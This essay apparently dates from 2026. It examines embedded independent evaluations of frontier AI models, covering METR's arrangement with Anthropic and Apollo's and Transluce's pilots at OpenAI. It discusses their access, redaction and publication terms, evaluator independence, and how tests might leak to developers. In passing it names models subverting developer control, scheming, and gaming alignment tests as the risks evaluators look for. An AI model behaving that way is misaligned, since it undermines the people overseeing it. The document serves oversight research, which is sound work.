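Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety because some of the information would help attackers or reveal commercial secrets, so it would let outsiders see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has company equipment and a workspace. The Japanese journalist Akinai Kanehiro (2026) describes the team's access as nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Boero (2026) points out in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's publications.

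OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as partners. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give each organisation's terms in detail. The table compares these terms with METR's position at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
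|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Staff | Six | Six | A team that OpenAI must approve |
| Access | Internal tools and systems, nearly as for Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, evaluation results, records of monitoring, some researchers | A handful of models with their full reasoning, selected alignment tests, many transcripts, safety documents |
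| Redaction | Anthropic may remove non-public information | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | No veto; METR may disclose whether redactions affected its findings | Two reports; Apollo may explain how redactions affected them | Transluce controls the text, but may not publish results on internal-only models |

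METR's work at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. It begins with OpenAI's largest training run so far to use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. It can set its own priorities and run its own experiments, but only on that run and with the agreed access. OpenAI and METR intend to assess the company's monitoring later.

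Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, has a different role. It will use its methods to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its reports are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it plans to publish some findings. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. The distinction between contract work and evaluation matters because an engineer who helps fix a training run and later evaluates the model would partly be judging their own work.

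### How far the access goes

Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of partners but concluded that the programme doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge. Transluce agrees that its own pilot doesn't fulfil it, and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It expects a fuller assessment in early 2027.

Access to staff is a particular weakness. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, argues that conversations with employees help evaluators find what they have missed. She thought only two of the four partners could really talk to employees, and noted that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation.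 This requirement could easily discourage an employee who wants to report a problem.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule is reasonable because an employee's casual remark may be wrong or out of date, but it also lets OpenAI keep true and important information out of the report by declining to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

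OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. This answer is reasonable for a first trial if OpenAI does widen the access. Transluce has promised to publish which access requests OpenAI approved and which it declined, which makes progress easier to judge.

The restriction on internal-only models is harder to defend. One of the main arguments for embedded evaluation is that models can be dangerous while only the company uses them, yet Transluce can't publish its results on those models. Its unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company will see them. The public won't see the results for a model until OpenAI releases it, which may never happen.

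### What readers learn from a redacted report

On 5 November, METR published its first large report under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

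METR had more freedom here than under older terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the company's August report for METR, under a contract that let Anthropic veto the review and redact any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed only minor points after the company's comments. The report discussed here was heavily cut despite its freer terms. The likely reason for the difference is that the earlier reviewers had seen only Anthropic's written report and had few secrets to reveal, whereas companies have more to remove when evaluators see more.

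METR had the right to describe the redactions, which makes them less of a problem. Its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. But they still can't judge the missing evidence for themselves. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it, so another expert might have interpreted it differently.

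Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field isn't ready to rely on private judgements of this kind. Financial auditors use settled methods to check claims that companies make in a standard form. AI companies don't make such clear claims about safety, and there is no accepted method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies publish alignment test results, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught the models to game those tests. In her view, researchers need the evidence itself to develop better standards.

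Apollo has proposed a way to give auditors something definite to check. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), it sets out four claims that a developer should be able to support:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer's control.
- Strong tests find no tendency towards such subversion.
- The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
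- If the model reasoned about subversion, the developer would notice.

Apollo's work at OpenAI is based on these claims. An outside evaluator can check only the claim about tests. Checking the others requires training records, logs of internal use and the model's reasoning, so the evaluator needs to work inside the company. The list answers only part of Cotra's objection, because it makes the question precise without providing a settled method of answering it, and redactions can still hide the evidence.

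### Independence and authority

Better access doesn't make an evaluator independent. Before Anthropic announced its terms, Gyges argued that METR couldn't seriously check the company because METR had too few staff, Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time, and people at the two organisations were too close. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with comparable personal ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

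The strongest objection is still that evaluators lack authority. METR's right to publish without a veto makes a bad finding harder for Anthropic to ignore, but METR can't order the company to do anything. A bank supervisor has legal authority, and the bank can't ask them to leave. The objection about resources is weaker, since METR secured commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, although qualified people may still be scarce.

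METR is fairly independent financially. It is funded by donations and has a policy of avoiding conflicts of interest or disclosing those that remain. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators rule out holding shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. Few evaluators could be fully independent operationally, because all of them need the developer's models to do their work. This conflict is still much smaller than that of Scale AI, which sells training data to companies it ranks.

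Goodfire is the hardest case. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a company that may sell itself to the developer it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer. OpenAI's protocols for the programme cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which would be especially useful here.

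The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, publishes a standard of minimum operating conditions called AEF-1. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. A common format makes it easier to compare Transluce's terms with those of other evaluators and to see whether any rights are missing. Apollo Research also calls its own proposals a minimal starting point. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation programmes may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

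Access and resources are the easiest of these conditions to write into a contract, while the weight given to findings is much harder to secure. Transluce has partly addressed this by negotiating a route for disputes, which start with its contact at OpenAI and can then go to the company's executives and the board's committee. If that isn't enough, Transluce can also raise concerns with the committee directly. A stronger term would require the company to respond publicly to each serious finding before it releases the model. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. An assessment that relies on one team's visit to one company is hard for others to repeat.

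### Legal duties

The EU AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and the EU's voluntary Code of Practice (2025) gives them one way to show that they comply. Developers that sign the Code's safety chapter commit to having such models tested by qualified, independent evaluators as well as by their own teams. They may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they search early and can't find a qualified evaluator.

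The Code also expects rigorous testing, and one of its examples is keeping test data out of training. Developers can do this by separating test data from training data and respecting canary strings, unusual pieces of text that mark a file as part of a test so that filters can remove it. This addresses the most direct misuse of an evaluator's test, but it doesn't clearly cover using the test for validation or buying similar tasks, so evaluators still need to address those in their contracts.

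### Does working inside expose the tests again?

Embedded evaluators have published much more about protecting the developer's secrets than about protecting their own tests. Transluce may run some of its own tools and tests on OpenAI's models, using devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides. METR's team uses equipment from Anthropic. These arrangements don't show that the companies read the evaluators' files, but they probably leave the tests more exposed than ordinary testing from outside does.

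An evaluator that tests from outside can at least keep the answers and marking programs on its own computers. If it works on the developer's machines, the developer may administer the systems that hold them. The company could promise not to look, but its security staff may have good reasons to monitor computers that hold its most valuable secrets. The conflict resembles the one between Anthropic and ARC Prize over request logs, except that here the logs could include the answers.

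A developer can also learn from how the evaluator behaves. OpenAI decides on each of Transluce's requests for further access, so it can infer from them what Transluce suspects. OpenAI also reads the report before publication, and a draft may describe tests that the evaluator would rather keep for the next model. The developer can act on this information without bad faith, because a helpful engineer who hears what the evaluators are looking for will naturally try to fix it.

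However, much embedded work doesn't depend on secret questions. Apollo and Transluce will spend part of their time on records of past training, transcripts and the developer's own tests. The developer can't prepare a model for questions about training that has already happened, but it could choose which records to show, so broad access protects the evaluator better than secrecy does in this work.

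An embedded evaluator may also be able to find out whether earlier tests leaked. Apollo will see relevant training data at OpenAI and could search it for scenarios like its own. This would help to show how closely the training resembled the tests, a question the anti-scheming study left open for outsiders. The evaluator could search for exact copies without bringing the test in readable form, by hashing each short run of words and looking for the same hashes in the training data. This search would miss paraphrases. To find those, the evaluator would have to bring the test items inside the company or compare the two sets of files in an enclave.

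The safest course is probably for the evaluator to divide its tests before working on site. It can use some tasks at the company and treat them as shared from then on. It can keep the rest on its own systems and use them to test the released model from outside, with zero data retention. Comparing a later model's scores on the two groups could then reveal a leak, but if either group is small, the comparison could detect only a large leak, as with FrontierMath.

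The contract should cover the on-site tasks too. It could bar the developer from copying them, training on them or using them for validation, and require it to delete any left on its machines when the evaluators leave. An embedded team is unusually well placed to check whether the developer complies, as long as it keeps its access to the training data after its tests end.
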